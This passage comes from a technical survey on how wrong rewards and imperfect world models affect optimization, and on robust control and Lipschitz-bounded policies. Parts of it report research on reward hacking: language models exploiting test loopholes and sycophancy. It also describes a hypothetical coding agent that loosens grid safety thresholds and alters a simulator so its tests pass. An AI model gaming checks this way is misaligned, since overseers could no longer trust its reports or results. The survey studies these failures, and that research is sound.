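Other finite sets offer no protection. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and one of its two settings has a 1% chance per step of breaking it permanently. If the world model has the settings swapped, the optimizer will choose the wrong policy even from a set of just two, one for each setting. No one has yet found a general condition that separates safe finite sets from unsafe ones.

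Most structured parametric families are infinite but have few dimensions. Suppose a controller turns a heater on or off and its sensor distinguishes 100 temperatures. A randomized policy then consists of 100 probabilities, one for each temperature, while a smooth family with three parameters forms a surface of at most three dimensions in the space of all such policies. A policy on that surface cannot be varied in all 100 directions without leaving the family, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. The family may or may not be safe, as two examples from Skalse and colleagues show.

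As an illustration, suppose policies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy values of 2, 1 and 1. One set contains A and every mixture of B and C. All the mixtures have a proxy value of 1, below A's 2, so the proxy never reverses the true order of two policies in this set. A second set contains B and every mixture of A and C. A mixture of 40% A and 60% C has a true value of 0.8 and a proxy value of 1.4, while B has a value of 1 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the mixture above B although B is better. Both sets avoid the impossibility theorem, but only the first is safe with this proxy.

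A family consisting only of mixtures of A and C is a more extreme case. Its policies lie on a single line, so a proxy ranks all of them correctly, reverses the whole ranking, or ties them all. The whole family is safe if the proxy ranks A and C correctly, but training selects the worst member if the proxy reverses them.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculated how one restricted family performs under two different errors. A system produces one of five outputs, and its baseline behavior earns an average true reward of 0.31. The family has one parameter t, between −2 and 2, and gives output i a probability proportional to

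p(i) · exp(t · f(i)),

where p(i) is the baseline probability and f(i) is a fixed number for each output. The comparison is an unrestricted optimizer, which can shift probability among the outputs in any way but pays a small penalty for leaving the baseline.

The restriction helped when the proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs. Under unrestricted optimization, the true reward first rose to 0.67, then fell to 0.40 as optimization grew stronger. The restricted family ended at 0.60 because it could not concentrate all its probability on the most overrated output. When the proxy instead overrated a common output with no true value, the restricted family ended at 0.04. Wahi's formula for the unrestricted optimizer gives about 0.09 at the same strength as before, so the restriction slightly lowered the true reward in this case.

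Shrinking a policy class can never raise the largest proxy error in it. But an optimizer selects the policy with the highest proxy score, and in a small class that policy can be very poor.

### A safe planning horizon

Planning over a shorter horizon limits the harm from a wrong world model on every policy set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes the definition of exploitation to ignore small reversals. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than a tolerance τ in the real environment and the other is better by more than τ in the model.

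Let m be the model error, meaning the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The model's error about any policy's total reward is then at most

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)m).

A reversal larger than τ on both sides requires an error larger than τ for at least one of the two policies. Setting the expression above equal to τ and solving for h therefore gives the safe horizon,

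H(τ, m) = ½ · [ (1 + τ) + √( (1 − τ)² + 4τ/m ) ].

If h is at most H, no reversal can exceed the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. Total reward over 11 steps is at most 11, so the tolerance is about 9% of the maximum.

The machine with the swapped settings shows that the formula cannot be improved in general. At a horizon of 11, the good setting is worth 11 and the setting that can break the machine is worth 11/1.1 = 10. The model swaps these values, so the reversal is exactly 1. At any longer horizon, the reversal exceeds the tolerance.

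The safe horizon grows slowly as model error falls. At a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√m, so cutting the model error from 0.01 to 0.0001 extends the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101. A discount factor of 0.99, which is common in practice, requires a model error of about 0.0001. The formula agrees with the 2015 finding that less accurate models call for shorter horizons, but it covers any kind of model error, including errors that more data would not remove.

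The condition is hard to meet because m is the worst error over all states and actions, including those the training data rarely cover. m also does not account for how close a wrong prediction is to the correct state. Suppose a model of a house divides temperature into intervals of 0.1 degrees and always predicts one interval too high. It assigns all its probability to the wrong state, so m = 1 and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps, even though the model might be good enough for heating the house.

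### Limiting capability by the right amount

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward for outcomes. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. A sufficiently capable agent could lower the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

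They compare this agent with uninformed policies, which contain no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. They then ask how much information a proxy needs to contain before maximizing it is safe. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) · KL(v ‖ u).

Here v is the lowest acceptable value and u is slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The factor p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome.

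With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the divergence is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit. The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Real preferences generalize much better. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the number of bits can still be prohibitive because a whole cluster may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. The strength of this argument depends on how broad the clusters are.

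A second theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capability. Let P₀ spread probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses the distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where λ sets the optimization pressure. For any positive information budget, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and a positive λ at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. Too much pressure leads to catastrophe in their model, and no pressure leaves the agent no better than uninformed.

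The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. The divergence is infinite for any distribution that includes policies other than the best uninformed ones, so the agent can only shift probability among those. The theorem therefore also requires some chance that they differ in true value. It shows that some λ yields a gain with a suitably chosen proxy, but it does not identify that λ or cover every proxy a designer might have, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

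Staying close to a baseline is not always safer. Wahi gives an example with three worthless outputs, of which the proxy rewards only one. The proxy overestimates a policy that moves a short distance toward the rewarded output (a divergence of 0.013 from the baseline) more than one that moves much further in another direction (a divergence of 0.280).

### Experiments with larger and smaller policies

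Experiments can show whether optimizers find the reversals that the theorems allow. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine wrong rewards in four simulated environments. They varied the size of the policy networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and measured the true reward each policy earned.

| Environment | Wrong rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly as networks grew |
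|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (a video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, a policy controlled self-driving cars that were merging onto a highway. The true reward favored short commutes, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which left those passengers stuck but kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast. No one could have predicted this change from the smaller networks' results.

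Other forms of capability besides network size also mattered. In the traffic environment, Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration command to a multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID environment, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly. Coarse actions or inputs can therefore restrict a policy even when its network is large.

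Riverraid is the counterexample. One proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Limiting the network's size would have lowered the true reward without preventing any harm. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. The other proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Larger networks did no harm under that proxy, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

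In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across test runs, even for policies that exploited the difference between them. A designer who checks a proxy only by this correlation could miss this exploitation.

### Policy size in language models

In language models, size has mattered less than these results might suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a large reward model as the source of true scores and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the imitations. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed

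d · (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and α and β are fitted constants. The true score rises until d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its true score declined.

Policy size barely affected where this curve peaked. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. The larger model started better and gained less. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warned that more capable models might actively manipulate the reward model, which could break the pattern.

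Adding a penalty on divergence from the initial model stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not improve the true score at any given divergence. In that experiment, how far the policy moved mattered, but the penalty had no advantage over ending training early.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) also finds that the useful distance depends on the quality of the reward. In its experiments, performance grew roughly as

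√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. The law fitted well across model sizes. Once K passes the level set by log M, further movement brings no benefit. More comparisons raise that level slowly: going from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log M and raises the attainable performance by about 41%.

Smaller models can even be more exposed to simple errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models, and models with a smaller divergence budget, relied more on simple features such as answer length. If the training data favor long answers, a less capable policy may learn little beyond writing long answers.

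Larger models can be better at exploiting more complicated errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of twelve models in which larger ones showed more sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user regardless of the facts. The suggested reason is that larger models infer a user's beliefs more accurately.

Programming tasks may favor larger models in the same way. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) rewarded models for passing an incomplete set of software tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. During training, a 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate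 on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. The share of its solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones approached 0.65.

A smaller model is not necessarily safe, however. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) created text versions of simple safety tests in which an agent moves around a grid. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the visible reward and the hidden safety objective at every model size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models settled on strategies that earned reward locally before they had discovered safer ones, and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem.

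Beigi and colleagues also took a 14-billion-parameter model that was already using the loopholes, closed two of the three, and continued training. The model switched to whichever loophole remained, which then accounted for 85 to 91% of its exploits. Training on the complete tests instead cut the exploitation rate from 0.40 to 0.03. When they restored the incomplete tests, the model resumed regular exploitation within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time. A restriction that blocks only the known exploits can therefore redirect the optimizer to the ones that remain, and temporarily correcting the reward may not undo what the policy has learned.

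## Feedback laws with few parameters

A small policy class can still contain fragile policies. In feedback control, engineers have proved guarantees for some of the simplest rules and found counterexamples for others.

### PID control and the linear-quadratic regulator

Adding a third term to the PI heating controller gives proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

u_t = K_P · e_t + K_I · (e_1 + … + e_t) + K_D · (e_t − e_{t−1}).

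The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes, so the controller can ease off before reaching the target. It also amplifies sensor noise, since a sudden half-degree jump in the reading adds half of K_D to the command.

Linear state feedback uses more measurements. The rule is

u = −Kx,

where x lists deviations from the desired state, such as a cart's position and speed errors. The matrix K has one row for each actuator and one column for each deviation.

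The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard way to choose K. Suppose the next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise. The designer picks weights Q for deviations and R for effort, and the regulator minimizes the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. If A and B are known, solving a matrix Riccati equation gives K. The resulting rule is optimal among all policies, so restricting the class to linear rules loses no performance as long as the model and the objective are right.

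If A and B are unknown, the designer can estimate them from data or search for K directly. The policy search algorithm in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) runs the system twice, once with a small random change added to K and once with the same change subtracted from K. It then moves K toward the version that scored better, in proportion to the difference in scores. On a three-state system whose deviations grow by about 2.4% per step without control, this search found nearly optimal controllers, but designing K from estimates of A and B needed orders of magnitude less data.

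### What the regulator's margins guarantee

A system with one state shows how much error the regulator tolerates. Suppose

dx/dt = ax + bu, with a > 0,

so that x moves away from zero unless the controller acts. Minimizing the total of qx² + ru² over time gives u = −kx, with

bk = a + √(a² + b²q/r).

The product bk is always greater than 2a. If the actuator delivers m times the expected force, then dx/dt = (a − mbk)x, and x returns to zero whenever m > a/(bk). That threshold is always below one half. For example, with a = b = 1 and q/r = 3, the gain is k = 3 and the system is stable for any m above 1/3.

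The same guarantee holds with more states and, under a mild condition on R, with several actuators. The system stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor from one half to infinity, or if the feedback lags by up to 60 degrees (one sixth of a cycle). It therefore tolerates an adversary halving a motor's strength, or a model that overestimates that strength by a factor of two.

The guarantee does not cover performance. In the example, a steady push of size 1 moves the state by 0.5 when the motor works normally and by 2 when it works at half strength. A gain error and a lag can also combine to cause instability, even when each is within its limit. The theorem assumes that the controller acts continuously and measures the whole state exactly. If the example's controller updates its command only ten times a second, the system becomes unstable once m exceeds about 6.7.

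### Doyle's counterexample

Few controllers can measure the whole state, so engineers often add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by simulating the system and correcting the simulation with each new measurement. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, this filter is the optimal estimator. Combining it with the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is also optimal.

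Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins this controller guarantees. The whole abstract reads "There are none." The proof is an example with two states and one measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,
y = x₁ + v.

Here w is a disturbance of intensity σ and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller applies −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in its prediction of y, where

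f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the expected force, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The system can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

Since d and f are both above 4, the upper limit is always below 1.0625. With q = σ = 1,000, the limit is about 1.0009, so an actuator just 0.1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ bring both limits as close to 1 as desired. The filter's simulation uses the wrong actuator strength, so its estimates drift from the true state, and large values of d and f make the controller react strongly to those errors.

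Skogestad's undated letter to Doyle, *doyle counterexample*, compares several controllers for the same system. All three optimal designs below use q = 1:

| Controller | Gain factors tolerated | Delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, measuring both states | 0.47 to infinity | 0.27 s |
| LQG as in Doyle's example, with σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.13 s |
| LQG designed for a huge disturbance at the actuator | 0.47 to 167 | 0.27 s |
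| PID with standard tuning | 0.33 to infinity | 0.08 s |

The PID controller uses the same single measurement as the LQG controllers, so the lack of a second measurement does not by itself explain LQG's poor gain margin. Doyle suggested designing the filter for a fictitious disturbance, which restores most of the regulator's margins but makes the estimates less accurate. The PID controller tolerates the widest range of gains but the least delay. Skogestad asks whether engineers rarely meet Doyle's problem in practice because they choose reasonable weights.

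Doyle's controller has a fixed form, two tuning numbers and a proof of optimality, yet a tiny modeling error can destabilize it. The optimization used only m = 1, so it did not penalize controllers that depend on that exact value.

### Tuning a fixed form for the worst case

Structured H-infinity synthesis includes such errors and disturbances in the tuning. The engineer fixes the controller's form, for example as a PID controller, and adjusts its parameters θ to solve

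min over θ of max over ω of σ_max(T_θ(iω)),

while keeping the closed loop stable. T_θ describes how disturbances affect the quantities that the engineer wants to keep small, ω is the frequency of the disturbance, and σ_max is the largest amplification at that frequency. The maximum over all frequencies, called the H-infinity norm, is the closed loop's gain.

In the one-state example, a steady push is amplified the most, by a factor of 1/(mk − 1). To keep this factor at or below 1 even when the motor works at half strength, k must be at least 4. The regulator's gain was k = 3, which minimized cost at m = 1. The rule has the same form with either gain, but the larger gain uses more effort and passes on more sensor noise.

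H-infinity methods from the 1980s solved Riccati equations and left the controller's form free, according to *Structured Controller Parameter Tuning for Power Systems* (2019). Apkarian and Noll explain in *Optimization-based control design techniques and tools* (2019) that fixing the form requires a different kind of optimization. As θ changes, the worst frequency can jump, creating a kink in the objective where ordinary gradient methods can fail. The problem is also non-convex, so a search may stop at a controller that is not the best in the class. Gumussoy and Overton address both difficulties with a hybrid of several search techniques in *Fixed-Order H-infinity Controller Design via HIFOO, a Specialized Nonsmooth Optimization Package* (2020), and report results competitive with those of other methods on standard problems.

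A search that stops early loses some performance, but the norm of the controller it found is still a valid bound for the model. Uncertain physical parameters are harder because the designer must also find their worst combination. *Parametric robust structured control design* (2014) tunes fixed-form controllers against such parameters, and *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025) searches for the worst combination. If that search misses a bad combination, the bound does not cover it. Earlier applications of structured design include refining the orbit controller of the Rosetta space probe and designing controllers for European launch rockets.

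### Linear policies for simulated robots

In the 2010s, researchers usually trained neural networks for simulated walking robots and assumed that these tasks needed them. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tested two simpler families in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They used linear policies and weighted sums of fixed random sine functions of the measurements, training only the weights in the sums. Mania and colleagues then trained linear policies by random search.

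| Task | Linear, gradient training (2017) | Random features (2017) | Earlier networks | Linear, random search, best run (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

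The random-search scores are the best over many training settings and three random seeds, so they show what linear policies can do but not how reliably training finds them. With 100 seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks and 20% on the walker. The policy matrix has 33 entries for the hopper but 6,392 for the humanoid, so "few parameters" is relative.

Random search exploited the reward and the simulator even when the policies were simple. The humanoid earned 5 points for every step it stayed upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned almost 5,000. Random search found policies that did this until Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. Other runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backward or moved in a swirl. Recht concluded in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that success on these benchmarks seemed to depend more on exploiting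 MuJoCo's approximations than on learning reasonable ways to walk.

The policies were also fragile. In the standard tasks, each robot started from nearly the same position, and a small push could make a trained walker fall. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the starting positions, sometimes placing the walker on the ground, and trained policies to get up as well as walk. They then tested the trained walkers and hoppers with half-second pushes, which were absent from training. Varied starts made the policies much more robust, and policies with random features resisted pushes best. The linear walker could get up and move forward, but less efficiently than a network or a policy with 500 random features. The range of starting positions in training therefore mattered at least as much as the form of the policy.

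Reducing a network's size can improve robustness somewhat. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared networks with 64 and 16 units in each of two hidden layers in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The smaller networks often did better under noise or changed physics, though not in every task. Across seven variants of one training method, higher training scores correlated with lower robustness in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. Seven variants are too few to make any single correlation reliable, but the pattern suggests that choosing policies by training score can favor fragile ones.

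### Tests of walking controllers in 2025 and 2026

In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agents an hour to write each controller, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. Some tasks required at least 90% of a trained network's score. Most of the successful hopper and walker controllers were linear rules with a clock for the gait, and the agents found the gains by search. The best hopper controller scored 3,450 against the network's 3,532, and the best walker controller scored 5,265 against 4,701.

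Wei and colleagues then changed the robots' physics. They also tested SIMBICON, a walking controller from 2007 that switches between target poses and adjusts foot placement to keep its balance. The table shows how often each controller stayed upright and moved forward in 16 runs:

| Controller | Score | Torso 20% heavier | Friction 30% lower | Motors 20% weaker | Gravity 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
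| Hopper, linear | 3,450 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Walker, linear | 5,265 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Walker, SIMBICON | 3,254 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON designed for speed | 6,315 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON designed for speed and robustness | 5,624 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the walker, robustness came with a much lower score. The two humanoid controllers belong to the same design family, but the agent that wrote the robust one had to meet robustness requirements as well as a target score. As in Doyle's example, the form alone did not provide robustness, but it allowed a robust controller when the task required one. But only two of nine sessions met both requirements.

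The ordinary humanoid network, which scored 5,579, passed only 62.5% of runs with weaker motors. Networks trained on varied physics did better at walking pace but did not match the robust SIMBICON controllers at higher speed. In the test with 100-newton pushes, however, one of these networks passed 95% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the best agent-written controller. Each network came from a single training run, so another run might have given a different result.

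The agents could test their controllers on only five starting conditions, and the results were sometimes too optimistic. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller passed at least 90% of the agent's last visible test but failed the hidden tests.

Recent walking research also combines learned policies with structure. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a policy sends 25 numbers to a conventional controller that plans steps and computes joint forces. Across 60 disturbance conditions, this system survived more often than a fixed planning controller. The paper cautions that a network controlling the joints directly could also be trained for those disturbances. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) compares humanoid policies in repeated trials and finds that separating terrain perception from stabilization matters more than the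 type of network. *RANDPOL* (2025) uses random features and trains only a small part of a network that controls a four-legged robot.

### Policies shaped like planners

Model-predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of actions at every step but carries out only the first. In 2017, Okada and colleagues built this procedure into a network called PI-Net. It predicts the results of many slightly different action sequences, estimates their costs, and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower costs. In *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, Pereira, Fan and colleagues (2018) cut the time and memory needed to train PI-Net to about one fiftieth. They trained it to imitate a conventional planner and compared it with ordinary networks of about the same size.

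PI-Net and an ordinary network that mapped the current state directly to an action both succeeded about 92% of the time at swinging up a pole attached to a cart. With a longer pole, PI-Net succeeded 91% of the time and the ordinary network 12%. When a drone carried more mass than in training, PI-Net completed a circular route in 99% of tests and the ordinary network in none. The networks were similar in size, so the difference came from how they were organized rather than how many parameters they had.

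PI-Net did worse in other tests. It followed the drone's circular route less accurately even under normal conditions, and it succeeded in only 61% of tests when the drone started farther from the route. A recurrent network that also produced a sequence of actions, but without a built-in cost calculation, succeeded in 96%. The learned versions were less robust than the conventional planner they imitated, which succeeded at least 99% of the time in every test.

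### Programs and formulas

A programmatic policy class is a small language in which training writes rules. One language for a racing simulator allows programs of the form

if B then E else E,

where B is a condition on the sensors and each E is a PID controller or another if-statement. In one example, the program uses the same PID gains everywhere but aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track.

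Earlier experiments found that such programs could drive on new tracks where neural networks crashed. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly, so they trained networks with half the weight on speed in the reward. The original networks had all crashed on four new tracks. Of the networks that learned their training track with the new reward, 76% completed one of these four tracks, 69% completed another, and all completed the other two. However, only 13 of 30 networks learned one training track and only 4 of 15 learned the other, so the programs may still be more reliable.

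In another experiment, agents learned to move around grids and were then tested on much larger ones. Earlier networks that saw the whole grid failed on all five large tasks. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only limited observations like those the programs had used, plus its own previous action. It solved four of the five large tasks perfectly, while the programs solved two. This is still evidence for restricting a policy, because a network cannot learn to rely on irrelevant details that it never sees. But the restriction that helped was on the inputs, and it did not require a programming language.

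A short formula can even be less robust than the network it imitates. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, fitted formulas to a trained network's behavior and then adjusted the constants to improve the score. They also tested a published formula for balancing a pendulum:

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27,

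where θ is the pendulum's angle from upright and ω its angular velocity. Its average score was −150, nearly the same as a deep network's −149. Then they changed how the simulator advances time, so that it updated position using the old velocity instead of the new one. The formula's average fell to −703, while the network's was −138. A computer-assisted proof showed that under the changed simulator, the formula could leave the pendulum moving in a repeating cycle forever without reaching balance.

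Cyranka and colleagues searched the original simulator for the starting conditions that gave the worst scores over 1,000 steps. One of their own formulas, which avoided division, still scored −9,870 in its worst run, compared with −927 for a network with ten hidden units and −426 for the deep network. An adversary who could choose the starting conditions could exploit such failures even if the average score was good.

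Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters, but they tested only two simple systems and a few controllers. The deep network had bad runs too. In the second system, where the controller has to swing up a pole on a moving cart, they searched for bad runs using a score that also subtracts points for the speeds of the cart and the pole. In one version of the simulator, the worst run they found for the deep network scored 307 at the original time step and about −396,000 at half that step.

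## Policies with bounded sensitivity to their inputs

The pendulum formula that failed when Cyranka and colleagues changed the simulator divides by cos θ, so when the pendulum is near horizontal, a tiny change in the measured angle can change the command by any amount. A Lipschitz bound excludes such formulas, however few parameters they have, and so limits what an adversary can gain by tampering with a policy's observations.

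### From one action to the whole loop

If a policy has Lipschitz bound L and an attacker can shift its observation by at most ε, any single action changes by at most Lε. A similar limit holds when the policy network scores a set of discrete actions and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities change by at most half as much as the scores. However, a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action can still switch actions after a tiny change if the top two scores are nearly tied.

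An attacker who acts at every step can do more damage. A false reading changes the command, the command changes the system, and the next reading contains both that change and a new error. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, limits how far these effects can build up. Let G be the gain of the controlled system, the largest factor by which it turns changes in the command into changes in what the policy measures. If the system is stable by itself and

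L · G < 1,

then a bounded attack has a bounded effect, however long it lasts.

For example, let x be a room's deviation from its target temperature in degrees, and u the deviation of heating power from its usual level, as a fraction of full power. Suppose that

x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.5u_t.

Holding u at 1 would eventually move the room by 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 degrees, so G = 5. With L = 0.1, the product is 0.5. If the room starts at its target, the policy leaves the power alone when the reading is on target, and the sensor error never exceeds half a degree, then the largest deviation X satisfies

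X ≤ 5 × 0.1 × (X + 0.5), so X ≤ 0.5.

The room stays within half a degree of its target. The power can change by 10% of full power, twice the limit for a single false reading.

This guarantee is conservative because it depends only on the size of the policy's response, not its direction. The room reaches the half-degree limit only if the policy adds heat when the reading is too high. The ordinary rule u = −0.1 × (reading) would keep the deviation within 0.17 degrees under the same attack. The theorem also gives no guarantee once L reaches 0.2, although u = −k × (reading) keeps this room stable for any k up to 3.8.

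The small-gain theorem does not apply directly to a system that is unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on a cart, because its gain is infinite. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, split the policy for such a system into a linear part that stabilizes the system and a remainder, then applied the small-gain condition to the remainder. On a cart-pole, this method could certify the policy against sensor errors of at most 0.014 degrees. Bounding the network's output directly over a range of inputs certified the policy against errors about five times larger, with the pole allowed to move 0.7 degrees.

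They also showed that an attack's timing matters. Random sensor errors of up to 0.07 degrees moved the pole by at most about 0.07 degrees in a million steps. Errors of the same size, timed to match the loop's natural oscillation, moved it by 0.44 degrees. A developer who tested only with random noise would have greatly underestimated the danger.

More detailed calculations can give tighter bounds than the small-gain theorem. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated spacecraft docking controller that adds a neural network's correction to a linear-quadratic regulator. The thrusters could be up to 5% stronger or weaker than expected. The small-gain method bounded the gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's motion at 1.79, while a calculation that tracked every neuron gave 1.15. That calculation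 requires a lot of computation for large networks. A less demanding method, which keeps some information about how the network and spacecraft interact, gave 1.23.

### Building the bound into the network

Spectral normalization gives each layer a bound of 1, and the bound for the network is the product of its layers' bounds. This product can greatly overstate the network's real sensitivity. Consider a network that computes

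|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

A network can compute |x| by sending x to two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1 and adding their outputs. Each weight matrix has a largest singular value of √2, so the product of the layer bounds is 2. But |x| never changes faster than x, because the two units are never active together. Spectral normalization would divide each matrix by √2, and the network would then compute |x|/2, which has only half the sensitivity the designer allowed.

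Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared spectral normalization with three other constructions. "Almost orthogonal" (AOL) layers rescale each matrix so that its singular values tend to end up near 1. Cayley layers make every singular value exactly 1, so that no direction shrinks. They take any square matrix P, form S = P − Pᵀ, and use the weights

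W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

The Sandwich layer bounds two weight matrices and the function between them together:

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Here σ is the activation function, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and the rows of the combined matrix [A B] are perpendicular and of length 1. The layer as a whole cannot amplify its input, although its individual weight matrices can. For example, the layer computes |x| exactly with a bound of 1 when A and B are the column vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, Ψ = I and b = 0.

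Cayley and Sandwich layers are direct parameterizations, meaning that every setting of their free parameters satisfies the bound, so ordinary gradient training cannot violate it. To obtain a bound of L instead of 1, the designer multiplies the network's input and output by √L.

### Pendulum swing-up and Pong

In the pendulum task, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Barbara and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks and ten Sandwich networks with about as many parameters. With L = 4, the Sandwich network scored −157 without disturbances, nearly the same as the ordinary network's −153. A delay of 0.1 seconds, or a small attack on the measurements, stopped the ordinary network from holding the pendulum upright. The Sandwich network still succeeded, with only minor oscillations under attack.

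At L = 3, performance fell even without an attack. The best policy for this task reverses the motor abruptly at certain angles and speeds, and an overly smooth policy cannot approximate it closely enough.

In the video game Pong, the policies saw images and chose paddle movements. A score of 21 is a perfect win, and a negative score is a loss. The unconstrained network scored 20.1. The table gives the scores without an attack, averaged over four trained networks for each setting:

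| Layer type | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 60 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | −20.2 | −19.4 | −18.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| AOL | −18.9 | −16.9 | −9.3 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
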